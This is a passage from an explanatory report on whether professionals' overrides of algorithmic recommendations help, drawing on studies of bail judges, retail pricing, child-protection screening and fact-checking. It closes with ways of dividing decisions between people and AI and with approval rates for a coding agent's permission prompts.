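Measuring whether overrides help requires estimating what would have happened in the same cases if the recommendation had stood. A shop can do this by blocking a random selection of overrides. A court can't block judges' decisions this way, but if it assigns cases almost at random, researchers can use the differences between judges. An agency can give its staff the algorithm in a random selection of cases, which shows whether the tool helps them but not whether their overrides improve on its recommendations.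 Occasionally a software fault shows staff the wrong recommendation, and researchers can study the effect of an error that nobody could ethically introduce on purpose in a child abuse case.

### Bail judges against their algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where 62 judges ruled on 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. A points-based tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on two risks, missing court and committing a new crime. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for new crime, about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, which was 18% of all recommendations.

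Some overrides reflect only a different view of how much risk to take, which tells us nothing about the judge's skill at prediction. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the comparison is with the 80% who have the lowest risk scores:

effect of the judge's discretion = M − A(R)

R is the share of defendants the judge releases, and M is the misconduct rate, the share of those released who then miss court or get arrested for a new crime. A(R) is what the misconduct rate would be if the algorithm chose the same number of people to release. A positive result means the judge did worse than the algorithm.

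Court records don't contain A(R), because of the selective labels problem. The researchers got around it by using the court's rota, which gives judges working similar shifts a similar mix of defendants:

1. Take all defendants at or below a certain risk score.
2. For each judge, plot the share of these defendants released against the misconduct rate of those released.
3. Draw a line through the judges' points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. Its height there estimates the misconduct rate if a judge released the whole group, as the algorithm would with that cutoff.
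4. Repeat with other cutoffs, to cover all the release rates that judges chose.

The line ends at a misconduct rate of 13.8% for the 84.5% of defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. A judge who released the same share and saw a misconduct rate of 16.2% would therefore have done 2.4 percentage points worse than the algorithm.

The average gap across all the judges was also that same 2.4 points, about a 15% increase in misconduct. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The 70% estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all judges.

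If the court released defendants at random, their misconduct rate would match the average for all defendants, which the researchers estimate at 14.7%. The rate among those whom judges actually released was 15.9%. The judges jailed about 17% of defendants and released a group that was, if anything, slightly riskier than average. Releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate per person released but increased the number of incidents, from about 13 per 100 defendants (83 released at 15.9%) to about 15 (100 released at 14.7%).

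The result depends on extending the lines correctly. A curve that follows the nearest judges more closely gives lower misconduct rates for the algorithm, which makes the judges look worse. The researchers also extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the worst about everyone beyond that point. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. A more sophisticated machine learning model lowered misconduct by a further 0.4 points on average, and 95% of judges did worse than that model.

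Dane County's judges, by contrast, did better than their scoring tool. But the two studies measure different things. The Dane County analysis evaluated the tool's recommendations at the county's own threshold, while Angelova and colleagues moved the threshold to match each judge.

### What the better judges did differently

The differences between judges persisted across cases, so luck alone doesn't explain them. The researchers compared each judge's performance in the first and second halves of their cases and found a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise. Judges who were predicted from their first-half cases to do 1 point worse than the algorithm did about 0.7 points worse than it, on average, in the second half.

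It was still hard to tell which judges were good. The average judge had about 610 cases and overrode about 110 recommendations. Even if every outcome were visible, 110 overrides would be enough to estimate a judge's override precision only to within about 9 percentage points either way. In roughly half of the overrides, the judge had jailed the defendant, so the outcome couldn't be observed. The researchers therefore compared two groups: judges who were very likely to be worse than the algorithm, and everyone else. The weaker group's misconduct rate was 3.5 points higher than the algorithm's, and the stronger group's was 1.5 points lower.

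The two groups overrode about equally often, for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. Experience, gender, race, political party and having been a prosecutor didn't predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, but the researchers tested many characteristics, so this difference might be due to chance.

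The researchers tested whether the stronger judges were better at using the algorithm's own inputs by training a separate model to imitate each group's decisions from those inputs alone. The two models performed almost identically. The stronger judges did better than their model and the weaker judges did worse than theirs, so the gap between the groups probably came from how they used information the algorithm lacked.

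Most of that information was on paper. Judges usually decided before the hearing, using a report that included the algorithm's inputs and other details, such as the defendant's address and any concerns a pretrial officer had noted. Weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They also gave too little weight to the officer's concerns, which did predict misconduct.

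Weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over their next four shifts. Stronger judges' rates hardly changed. The judge hearing the case had usually not been the one who released that defendant, and the case had no bearing on the others.

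In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when deciding whether to require bail, while the weaker ones said they gave more weight to race. Stronger judges were also more likely to order supervision (by 12.8 points) and drug or alcohol conditions (by 9.3 points), and less likely to set money bail.

The stronger judges' advantage may partly reflect these orders rather than better prediction. If supervision or treatment keeps people out of trouble, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate even without being any better at telling who is risky. The algorithm's estimated rate assumes roughly the conditions that judges impose on average, and an algorithm that only recommends release or detention cannot reduce risk by choosing those conditions.

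### Prices, stock and hiring

In Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), a car parts retailer tested the effect of letting its merchants override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, although they raised it for products in the growth stage of their life cycle. This is probably because a new part has little sales history for a tool to learn from, while a merchant may know which cars will soon need it. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports a similar pattern at a large retailer, where managers improved forecasts when past data were limited or conditions were uncertain, but did harm when they were under pressure from others in the business or had the wrong incentives.

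The best evidence on separating good overrides from bad ones comes from Zalando, an online fashion retailer. An algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country, and category managers can cut the price further. These managers follow fashion closely and may spot a trend before it appears in sales data. But each of their changes applies the same discount in every country, even though demand differs, and an average category contains about 39,000 products.

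*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments there. The first covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. To limit the risk to the business, the company included only the half of managers' price changes that looked worst in advance, comparing the predicted profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the algorithm's. It then blocked the changes for a random selection of these products. Blocking them raised prices by 30%, reduced revenue by 60% and increased profit by 237%. The profit increase was so large partly because some of these products would otherwise have made a loss.

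A company that stopped after the first experiment might have banned price changes altogether. The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked every price change for a random selection of those products, no matter how promising the change looked.

| | First experiment | Second experiment: products with a manager's change |
|---|---|---|
| Changes blocked | The half predicted to be worst | All |
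| Effect of blocking on price | +30% | +14% |
| Effect on revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Effect on profit | +237% | No significant change |

The average in the second experiment again hid a difference between good and bad overrides. Blocking the better-ranked half of the changes reduced profit, so those changes had been helping. Blocking the other half seemed to raise profit, but the estimate was too uncertain to confirm this. Grove and Meehl had suspected such a pattern, and the company could also tell in advance which overrides were likely to help. But both experiments were short and don't show what happened to stock that went unsold at the higher prices. Fashion loses value quickly, so some of that stock may have needed larger discounts later.

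The evidence from Zara, another fashion retailer, is weaker. According to IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations*, managers who followed a tool's advice on clearance prices in a pilot raised clearance revenue by almost 6%. After Zara introduced the tool more widely, managers sometimes overrode it more than half the time, and those who overrode it more brought in less revenue. But managers chose how often to override the tool. A manager stuck with unpopular stock might both bring in less revenue and override the tool to cut prices further, in which case the overrides would not have caused the low revenue.

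Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li dealt with a similar difficulty in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), a study of firms that tested job applicants. They compared managers with similar pools of applicants. According to Angelova and colleagues, managers who often overrode the test's recommendations made worse hires overall. If the managers had been using interviews to find good people with poor scores, those who made more exceptions should have made better hires.

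A count of correct decisions doesn't show whether overrides help unless it can be compared with the model's own accuracy. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a parts retailer whose managers overrode stocking recommendations about 48% of the time and made the right decision in 53% of cases, which could be better or worse than the model alone.

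### Child protection workers and a faulty score

The strongest evidence in favour of overrides comes from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on records of the family's contact with public services. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would have to leave home, the screen labelled an investigation "mandatory", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

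The county later found that a software fault had given the tool some wrong inputs, often zeros. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores workers saw with recalculated scores they should have seen. Most errors were small. But among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. They also investigated 57% of the reports marked mandatory by mistake, compared with 66% of all reports marked mandatory.

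The investigations suggest that the workers were right. Among investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the agency offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low, but to only 15% of the others. Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

A worker who ignored the tool would also appear to correct its errors, since a wrong score can't mislead someone who never looks at it. But the workers did change their behavior after the tool arrived, investigating 71% of reports that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58% before. The rate for these reports was about the same whatever score the screen displayed. The tool may have made workers pay more attention to the records behind the score, so they noticed serious histories even when the score didn't reflect them.

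They were well placed to do so because they heard the details of the call, which the tool did not use, and could still open the original records, which were correct. They had also learned to assess families before the tool existed. Vinas and colleagues tested doctors on a made-up disease, for which the doctors had none of these advantages, and the doctors mostly followed the wrong labels. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers who join after a tool is introduced may never learn to read the raw records.

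### A trial with injured children as the measure

The Allegheny study compared workers' decisions with a corrected score and with what investigators did next. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) measured what happened to the children. In a randomised trial in another US county, teams of about five social workers could see a risk score for some families but not others. The score predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years, using only past child welfare records. The teams also knew what the caller had just reported, and could ignore the score.

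The trial covered 4,681 children. Those in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions with injuries, or about 3 fewer per 100 children. The estimate is uncertain (p = 0.068), but a combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also fell. The teams seem to have got better at choosing which families to investigate, and the agency investigated no more families than before. Children the teams decided not to investigate went on to have fewer worrying hospital visits than similar children in the other group, and investigators found injuries more often in the children they did visit.

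The teams did this without following the score. They were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children when they could see the scores. Their notes mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes more often. Almost all the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. Grimon and Mills think that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, which left them more time to consider the new report.

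It is less certain that the workers improved on the algorithm than that it helped them. The law did not allow the agency to let the algorithm decide, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had chosen the same share of families to investigate, starting with the highest scores. They assumed that a child would have been no worse off without a visit if the workers had investigated but the algorithm would not have, which favours the algorithm. Workers who had the score still did slightly better than the algorithm alone under most assumptions about how much an investigation helps, but the difference was not statistically significant.

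They also tested a more modest rule that would require an investigation for the highest scores. Among children with the top score of 20 whom workers chose not to investigate, harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when workers couldn't see the score, but only 0.1 above when they could. A mandatory rule might therefore have helped when workers couldn't see the score, but would have added little when they could.

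### Whether the experts had other goals

Researchers usually judge an override by the outcome the algorithm predicts, which can make an expert with a different goal look incompetent even when they are doing the job well. In the child protection trial, the algorithm predicted which children were most at risk, but the workers had to decide which children an investigation would help. About 30% of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the past year, and another might have added little. The law also required a response to some reports regardless of the family's history. Leaving a high-scoring child without an investigation was therefore not necessarily an error.

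The objection is sometimes right, but it can excuse any override unless someone tests it. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, a preliminary paper by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, tested it with restaurant inspectors. A city department gave inspectors lists that mixed restaurants the inspectors had ranked highly with restaurants chosen by two algorithms. The algorithms' choices had over 50% more health violations than the inspectors' choices. One algorithm simply averaged each restaurant's past violations, and it did nearly as well as the other, a more complex model that also used online reviews. But inspectors were only half as likely to visit the algorithms' choices as their own, so the department lost much of the benefit.

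Inspectors might have had good reasons for these overrides. Suppose they find 4 violations per visit at restaurants they choose and 6 at those an algorithm chooses, but the algorithm's choices are further apart, so they can visit only 3 a day instead of 5. They would find 20 violations a day with their own choices and 18 with the algorithm's. Glaeser and colleagues checked whether the overrides reduced travel, and whether they favoured overdue inspections, more serious violations or more popular restaurants. They found little sign of any of these. Some evidence suggested that inspectors had their own rules of thumb about which restaurants were dirty, and rejected recommendations that conflicted with them. The inspectors didn't know that the recommendations came from an algorithm, so dislike of algorithms is an unlikely explanation. But the pilot lasted only eight weeks, and researchers can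 check only the goals they think of and can measure.

Angelova and colleagues ran similar tests on the bail judges. The results were similar when they counted only violent crime, only new crime or only missed court dates, so a willingness to accept more missed court dates to prevent violent crime doesn't seem to explain the judges' performance. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The weaker judges also didn't seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness. About a third of judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm among defendants of equal risk, but these tended to be the more accurate judges.

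It also matters whether the expert has the right to choose the goal. The judges' legal instructions were only to release most defendants while minimising misconduct. A judge who jails someone to punish them might achieve that aim, but has no right to choose it at that stage. The same is true of a judge who detains people to avoid blame, a motive that Albright's findings in Kentucky suggest is real. At Zara, the company wanted revenue, and the tool was designed to maximise it over the whole sale. Because their weekly reports showed them inventory, managers instead tried to clear their stock quickly, and they were not bad at it.

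Anyone who defends overrides on these grounds should therefore be able to name the other goal, show that the overrides advance it, and say who authorised it. If the goal is legitimate, the institution has learned that its algorithm predicts the wrong outcome or only some of the outcomes that matter.

### Where overrides have helped

| Setting | How researchers tested it | Result | Who knew something the tool didn't |
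|---|---|---|---|
| Bail in a US city | Near-random assignment of judges | Misconduct up 2.4 points; about 10% of judges beat the tool | Judges, but most used it badly |
| Parole in Georgia | Random assignment of officers | Stricter overrides reduced reoffending; lenient ones made no clear difference | Possibly officers |
| Car parts | Field experiment | Profitability down 5.77%, but up for growth-stage products | Probably merchants, for newer products |
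| Zalando's prices | Random blocking of changes | No clear effect on profit overall; the better-ranked half helped | Managers on trends; the algorithm on each country's demand |
| Zara's clearance prices | Comparison of managers | Managers who overrode more earned less | Unclear |
| Hiring | Comparison of managers with similar applicants | Managers who overrode more made worse hires | Managers, in principle |
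| Restaurant inspections | Lists mixing human and algorithmic choices | Much of the algorithms' benefit lost | Inspectors, with little sign that it helped |
| Allegheny hotline | Software fault | Workers partly corrected wrong scores | Workers, from calls and correct records |
| Child protection trial | Random access to a score | Injury admissions down 21%; workers did at least as well as the estimate for the tool alone | Workers, from the new report |

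Private information seems to be necessary for good overrides, but it isn't enough. The bail judges had plenty of it, and most would have done better without it. Child protection workers knew which important fact the tool had left out, the current report, and it was relevant to every case. The judges had a page of miscellaneous details, had to work out which ones mattered, and rarely found out whether those details had mattered.

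The child protection agency had kept the current report out of its algorithm, partly to remind workers that their own expertise was needed. Grimon and Mills suggest that giving an algorithm more data isn't always better when a person makes the final decision. That may be true for a tool that advises, but it would be an odd reason to limit an AI that could use the report better than the workers do. Their trial didn't compare how well an AI and the workers use the report.

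The settings also differ in that judges and inspectors mostly decided alone, while the child protection teams discussed each family. Discussion may have helped the teams catch mistakes, but the trial did not compare them with individual workers, and team size had no clear effect on children's outcomes.

### Overriding current AI

Most of these tools are much simpler than current AI. The bail tool added up points, and the child protection trial used a form of regression. The Georgia data cover people released between 2013 and 2015. The studies are good evidence of how professionals use discretion, but they can't show how often professionals would be right when they override a current model. Such a model could read the caller's account or the pretrial officer's notes, which only the professionals had in these studies.

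Some older field evidence comes from doctors and patients overriding written medical guidelines. Jason Abaluck and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, found that measurable differences between patients didn't justify most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In *A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (2022), Amy Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines. Angelova and colleagues, who summarise both papers, suggest that this may reflect the doctors' greater expertise. Doctors have good reason to choose well for their families, but lower adherence alone doesn't show that their choices were better.

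Most evidence on current medical AI still concerns whether it helps. The Digital Medicine Society reports that AI assistance in urgent care reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%. These figures don't show how often clinicians rejected the AI's advice, whether they were right to, or how the AI would have performed alone. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) warns that many claims of superhuman performance rest on narrow benchmarks or controlled tests, which leave out much of the uncertainty of everyday care.

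Medical Economics reports that in a 2026 *JAMA* article, the physician Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, having a person correct its errors is likely to make the results worse. They expect AI to be ready to work autonomously in some clinical workflows, and maybe many, by 2030. One co-author, Vinod Khosla, is a venture capitalist who invests in AI, so he has a financial interest in the conclusion.

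Their argument fits the laboratory averages and most of the bail judges, but Zalando's better-ranked price changes show that it may not hold for every kind of case. To find out whether its doctors also make some overrides worth keeping, a hospital would have to record the AI's recommendation, the doctor's decision and reason, and the patient's outcome. With a chatbot, it would also need to save the first recommendation, because the AI may change its answer when the doctor objects, and the final record would then show no override.

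## Dividing decisions between people and AI

In most of the studies so far, a person saw the AI's recommendation and then decided the case. An institution can also let the AI decide some cases by itself, combine separate judgements from a person and the AI, or have people write the rules and review only the exceptions. Each arrangement leaves people with different decision rights.

| Arrangement | Rights people keep | What they give up |
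|---|---|---|
| A person decides every case with the AI's advice | To decide each case | Nothing on paper |
| The AI decides the cases where it is confident, and people decide the rest | To decide the remaining cases and set the confidence threshold | Deciding the confident cases |
| A person and the AI judge separately, and a second person breaks ties | To outvote the AI if two people agree | One person's power to overrule the AI alone |
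| People set the policy and review exceptions | To set goals and limits, and to override the AI in the exceptions | Deciding ordinary cases |

An institution can add a right to contest the result to any of them.

### A thousand cases

Suppose an institution has 1,000 yes-or-no cases, of which 800 are ordinary and 200 are unusual. The AI is 97% accurate on the ordinary cases and 60% on the unusual ones. People who see its advice are 93% accurate on the ordinary cases and 75% on the unusual ones.

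| Who decides | Ordinary cases right | Unusual cases right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI decides everything | 776 | 120 | 896 |
| People decide everything, with advice | 744 | 150 | 894 |
| The AI decides ordinary cases, people unusual ones | 776 | 150 | 926 |

People and the AI get nearly the same total number of cases right, but people get 32 fewer ordinary cases right and 30 more unusual ones. Selective automation, which lets the AI decide where it is confident and sends the rest to people, gets the better of these two results in each group. It also leaves people with 200 cases to decide instead of 1,000.

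The gain comes entirely from sorting the cases. If the institution sent people 200 cases at random, it would get about 896 right, the same as the AI alone. It therefore needs a reliable sign of which cases are unusual, and the most common one is the AI's stated confidence.

### Where to draw the line

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, worked out how to choose which cases to automate. Let x be the AI's calibrated probability that the answer is yes. If the AI decides alone, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability max(x, 1 − x), the larger of the two numbers. Let V(x) be the probability that a person who sees x gets the case right. The AI should decide when

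V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

and the person should decide otherwise.

They applied this to fact-checking, where x is the probability that a statement is true. Three points on their estimated curve illustrate the rule.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | A person who sees it is right | Better decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
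| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

An institution can estimate V(x) from cases with known answers:

1. Calibrate the AI. Agarwal and colleagues sorted its raw scores into 200 groups and replaced each score with the share of statements in its group that were true.
2. Show people the calibrated probability and record whether they decide correctly.
3. Draw a smooth curve of their accuracy against x.
4. Automate wherever the curve falls below max(x, 1 − x).

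To predict the accuracy of a whole arrangement, the institution then averages people's accuracy at each x, weighted by how often that x occurs. This works only if people's accuracy depends on the probability they see and not on how the institution produced it. For example, people who see "70%" would have to be equally accurate whether every such case is a 70% case or half are 50% cases and half are 90% cases. If that holds, the institution can use one experiment to predict the results of many arrangements without trying each one.

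The curve also indicates that hiding the AI's exact probability from people, perhaps to make them think harder, would make them less accurate. Suppose the AI gives a probability of 24% in half the cases and 81% in the other half. People who see those numbers are right about 76% of the time on average. If they saw only the overall average, about 52%, they would be right about 62% of the time. People do best with the exact probability because the estimated curve bends upwards at both ends (it is convex).

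### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the curve in July 2024 with 1,501 American adults, who each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia. About 65% of the statements in the collection were true. Participants saw a probability from GPT-4o, which had no internet access, and could search the web themselves. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and greater accuracy raised their chance of winning $20.

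Participants were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. As in the thousand-case example, the similar averages hid large differences. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time. But when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had copied its answer.

In September 2024, the researchers tested five policies on 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under each policy.

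| Policy | What people saw | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides below 33% and above 69%; people decide the rest | The AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides up to 39% and from 68%; people decide the rest | Only the average for the cases left to them, 57% | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything | The AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three probabilities, like a traffic light | 73.2% | 72.5% |
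| People decide everything | Only the overall share of true statements | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The predictions were within 1.6 points of the results. The largest error was for people working without the AI, who did better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also slightly easier for people.

Selective automation beat advice on every case by 2.6 points and the AI alone by 1.6 points. Showing people the AI's probability for the cases left to them added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Nearly all the benefit came from giving each case to the better decider, rather than from people and the AI working on the same case. People spent an average of 45 seconds per statement with advice on every case and 16 seconds with automation and no advice, counting automated statements as zero.

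People still need to know how their cases are selected. Agarwal and colleagues considered a system that automatically accepts statements with a probability of being true above 58% and leaves the rest to people. They predicted that people who knew about this rule would judge 65.3% of the remaining statements correctly, compared with the 61.2% that people judged correctly when they thought they were seeing an ordinary mix. Reviewers who don't know that they receive only doubtful cases will expect too many of them to be true.

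### Why people did worse than the number on their screen

A person who combined the AI's probability perfectly with their own information would do at least as well on average as the AI alone. Participants who did worse might have trusted the AI too little or themselves too much. Agarwal and colleagues separated the two causes by comparing participants' answers with and without the AI's probability, and found that the main problem was overconfidence. In the July experiment, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true.

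In a simple model of how people combine evidence, a perfect reasoner gives a weight of 1 to both their own evidence and the AI's, if the two are independent. Participants gave their own evidence a weight of 1.6 and the AI's 0.8. Each weight is an exponent applied to the odds from that evidence. Suppose the AI's evidence favours "true" by 4 to 1, and a participant's web search favours "false" by 3 to 1. Starting from even odds, the correct conclusion is "true", by 4 to 3. But the participant treats the AI's evidence as 4^0.8, or about 3 to 1, and the search as 3^1.6, or about 5.8 to 1, and so answers "false".

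The researchers calculated that correcting the overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1, so telling these participants to trust the AI more would have done little for accuracy. In Agarwal's earlier study, distrust was the problem, because radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.87 and the AI's only 0.26. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities better but are warier of outside advice. That explanation is a guess based on two quite different groups, so an institution would have to measure its own staff to know which problem it has.

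### Replacing the AI with a better one

In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. They combined the curve from 2024 with the new model's probabilities for 5,000 statements, so they didn't need new participants.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
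| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division between them | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People would still decide about one statement in seven, but the gain over full automation would fall from more than two points to less than half a point. Most of those statements would be near the edge of the range, where people and the AI are about equally accurate. For each additional right answer, the institution needs about 20 human decisions with GPT-4o and about 35 with Sol.

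Requiring people to make every decision was slightly more accurate than using GPT-4o alone, but it would be 3.4 points less accurate than using Sol alone.

These predictions assume that people would judge the statements Sol is uncertain about as accurately as they judged those GPT-4o was uncertain about. People may do worse, since a statement that remains doubtful after an AI has searched the web may be hard for them too. Sol's accuracy is also probably higher than 86.4%. When the researchers checked 20 statements marked as Sol's errors, the official answer was incorrect or ambiguous for 12.

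Members of the public who check facts have little information that the AI lacks. A doctor who can examine the patient might keep a larger advantage over the AI, so a hospital would have to estimate its own curve.

### Separate judgements and a tiebreaker

If people handle AI advice badly, another solution is to stop giving it to them. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge each case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person who also hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

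The researchers tested this on 10 existing datasets of human decisions, more than 41,000 in total, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. They paired people who had judged the same case without AI, and compared the tree's answers with those of people who had received AI advice. The tree was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall.

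The reason was how each method resolved disagreements, which arose in about a third of cases.

| When a person and the AI disagreed | Share of all cases | Right after ordinary advice | Right after a tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI was wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their first answer, which protected them from the AI's errors but also made them reject most of its corrections. A tiebreaker has no first answer to defend. Per 100 cases, the tree gained about 8 right answers where the AI was right and lost about 4 where it was wrong.

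However, comparing the tree with ordinary advice can make it look better than it is. The tree gives the answer that at least two of the three judges chose, so the two people can overrule the AI only if both disagree with it. If errors are unrelated, two people who are each 75% accurate (odds of 3 to 1) together give odds of 9 to 1, which only match those of an AI that is 90% accurate. If the AI is more accurate than that, the tree does worse than the AI alone.

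| Accuracy of each person | The tree beats the AI alone if the AI's accuracy is below |
|---|---|
| 60% | 69% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 99% |

Real people often find the same cases difficult, so their agreement is weaker evidence and these limits are lower. In Berger and colleagues' data, tiebreakers caught only 47% of the AI errors that the first person had caught.

Ordinary advice can also beat the tree. Suppose people are 70% accurate, the AI is 90% accurate and their errors are unrelated. The tree gets 86.8% of cases right, while people who follow advice as reluctantly as those in the table get about 78%. But people who side with the AI in more than 84% of disagreements do better than the tree, even if they can't tell good advice from bad. People who can tell the difference can beat the tree while siding with the AI less often.

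Berger and colleagues found real examples in a task where people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People were only 51% accurate on their own, so they made poor tiebreakers for an AI that was 87% accurate. In three versions of the task where the AI explained its advice, people with advice did better than the tree. Ordinary advice also did better, by 1 to 3 points, when the tiebreaker came from the least accurate third of participants. When the tiebreaker came from the most accurate third, the tree did better by 6 to 17 points, so an institution should have its most accurate people break ties.

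The tree needs one human judgement for every case, and a second in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. That may be too much for a busy court or hospital, which could instead use the tree only for cases where the AI is uncertain. In the thousand-case example, suppose people are also 75% accurate on the 200 unusual cases without advice. If errors are unrelated, the tree would get about 157 of those cases right instead of 150, but would need about 90 tiebreaks.

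With the tree, no individual has the authority to overrule the AI, which many judges and doctors would find hard to accept. But for each final answer, at least one person has reached it without seeing the AI's answer, which isn't true when someone merely approves a recommendation.

### Giving advice only where it helps

An institution that must leave every decision to a person can still choose when the AI makes a recommendation. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) argue that the institution should judge a recommendation by how it changes the person's decision. A correct recommendation doesn't help if the person would have made the same choice without it. An AI that is often wrong can still be useful if people ignore its wrong recommendations.

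They tested this with 1,083 people who each decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants. Participants saw the job each applicant wanted but not the applicant's personality type, which only the algorithm used. All of the engineering applicants, 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants were good. A perfect reasoner who knew only the job or only the personality type would have been right 76% of the time.

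The standard algorithm recommended whatever was right for most applicants of a given type. Most type E applicants were good, so it recommended hiring them. But most were good only because the group included engineers, whom participants already knew to hire. Most type E applicants for the other jobs were bad. A "complementary" algorithm therefore left out the engineers and recommended against hiring type E. This was wrong for most type E applicants, but right for most of the ones that participants needed help with.

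| Advice | Correct hiring decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Standard | 76.2% |
| Standard, but silent where people should decide better | 78.8% |
| Complementary | 81.6% |
| Complementary, but silent where people should decide better | 80.1% |

With complementary advice, people did better than either a person or an algorithm could have done alone. They departed from the advice in about a quarter of cases, and when it concerned engineers, they were usually right to ignore it. In theory, withholding the advice in some cases should have helped further. It didn't, possibly because the resulting rule was harder to understand.

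A real institution rarely knows what private information its staff have, so McLaughlin and Spiess propose learning from the mistakes people make without advice. Suppose hiring a bad applicant is as harmful as rejecting a good one. For each type of applicant, the AI should recommend "hire" if more than half of those people rejected would have been good hires, and "don't hire" if more than half of those they hired were bad. Otherwise it should make no recommendation.

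In the experiment, the type D applicants whom participants rejected without advice were all good, so the AI should recommend hiring that type. Participants without advice hired about two thirds of type A applicants, and 43% of those they hired were bad. Rejecting all type A applicants would have been right 60% of the time, but participants' own decisions were right about 69% of the time, so the AI should give no advice on type A.

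This rule shouldn't make decisions worse on average if people follow advice at least as readily when they would otherwise have been wrong as when they would have been right, and if they decide no worse when the AI gives no advice. But the institution must know how the rejected applicants would have performed, which is the selective labels problem again. Participants also had a chart of every applicant's job, type and quality, so they could tell when to ignore the advice much more easily than a real manager could.

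People and AI can also divide the work within a single case. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) split the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. An AI rated all ten. Its ratings, combined with human ratings of only three aspects, predicted a paper's overall score almost as well as human ratings of all ten.

It was best to assign people the aspects where the AI's rating did not predict a person's view well and where that view affected the result. A large gap between human and AI ratings was a poor guide to which aspects people should rate. If the AI always rates clarity two points too high, the institution can subtract two points without asking anyone. These results come from past reviews, from which another AI extracted the human ratings, so they probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. Tan and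 colleagues would still have a person make the final decision.

### Approving every step of a coding agent

AI coding agents have asked people to make millions of small decisions they may not want to make. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. By default, it originally asked for permission before each of these actions. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an early Anthropic figure showing that users approved 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

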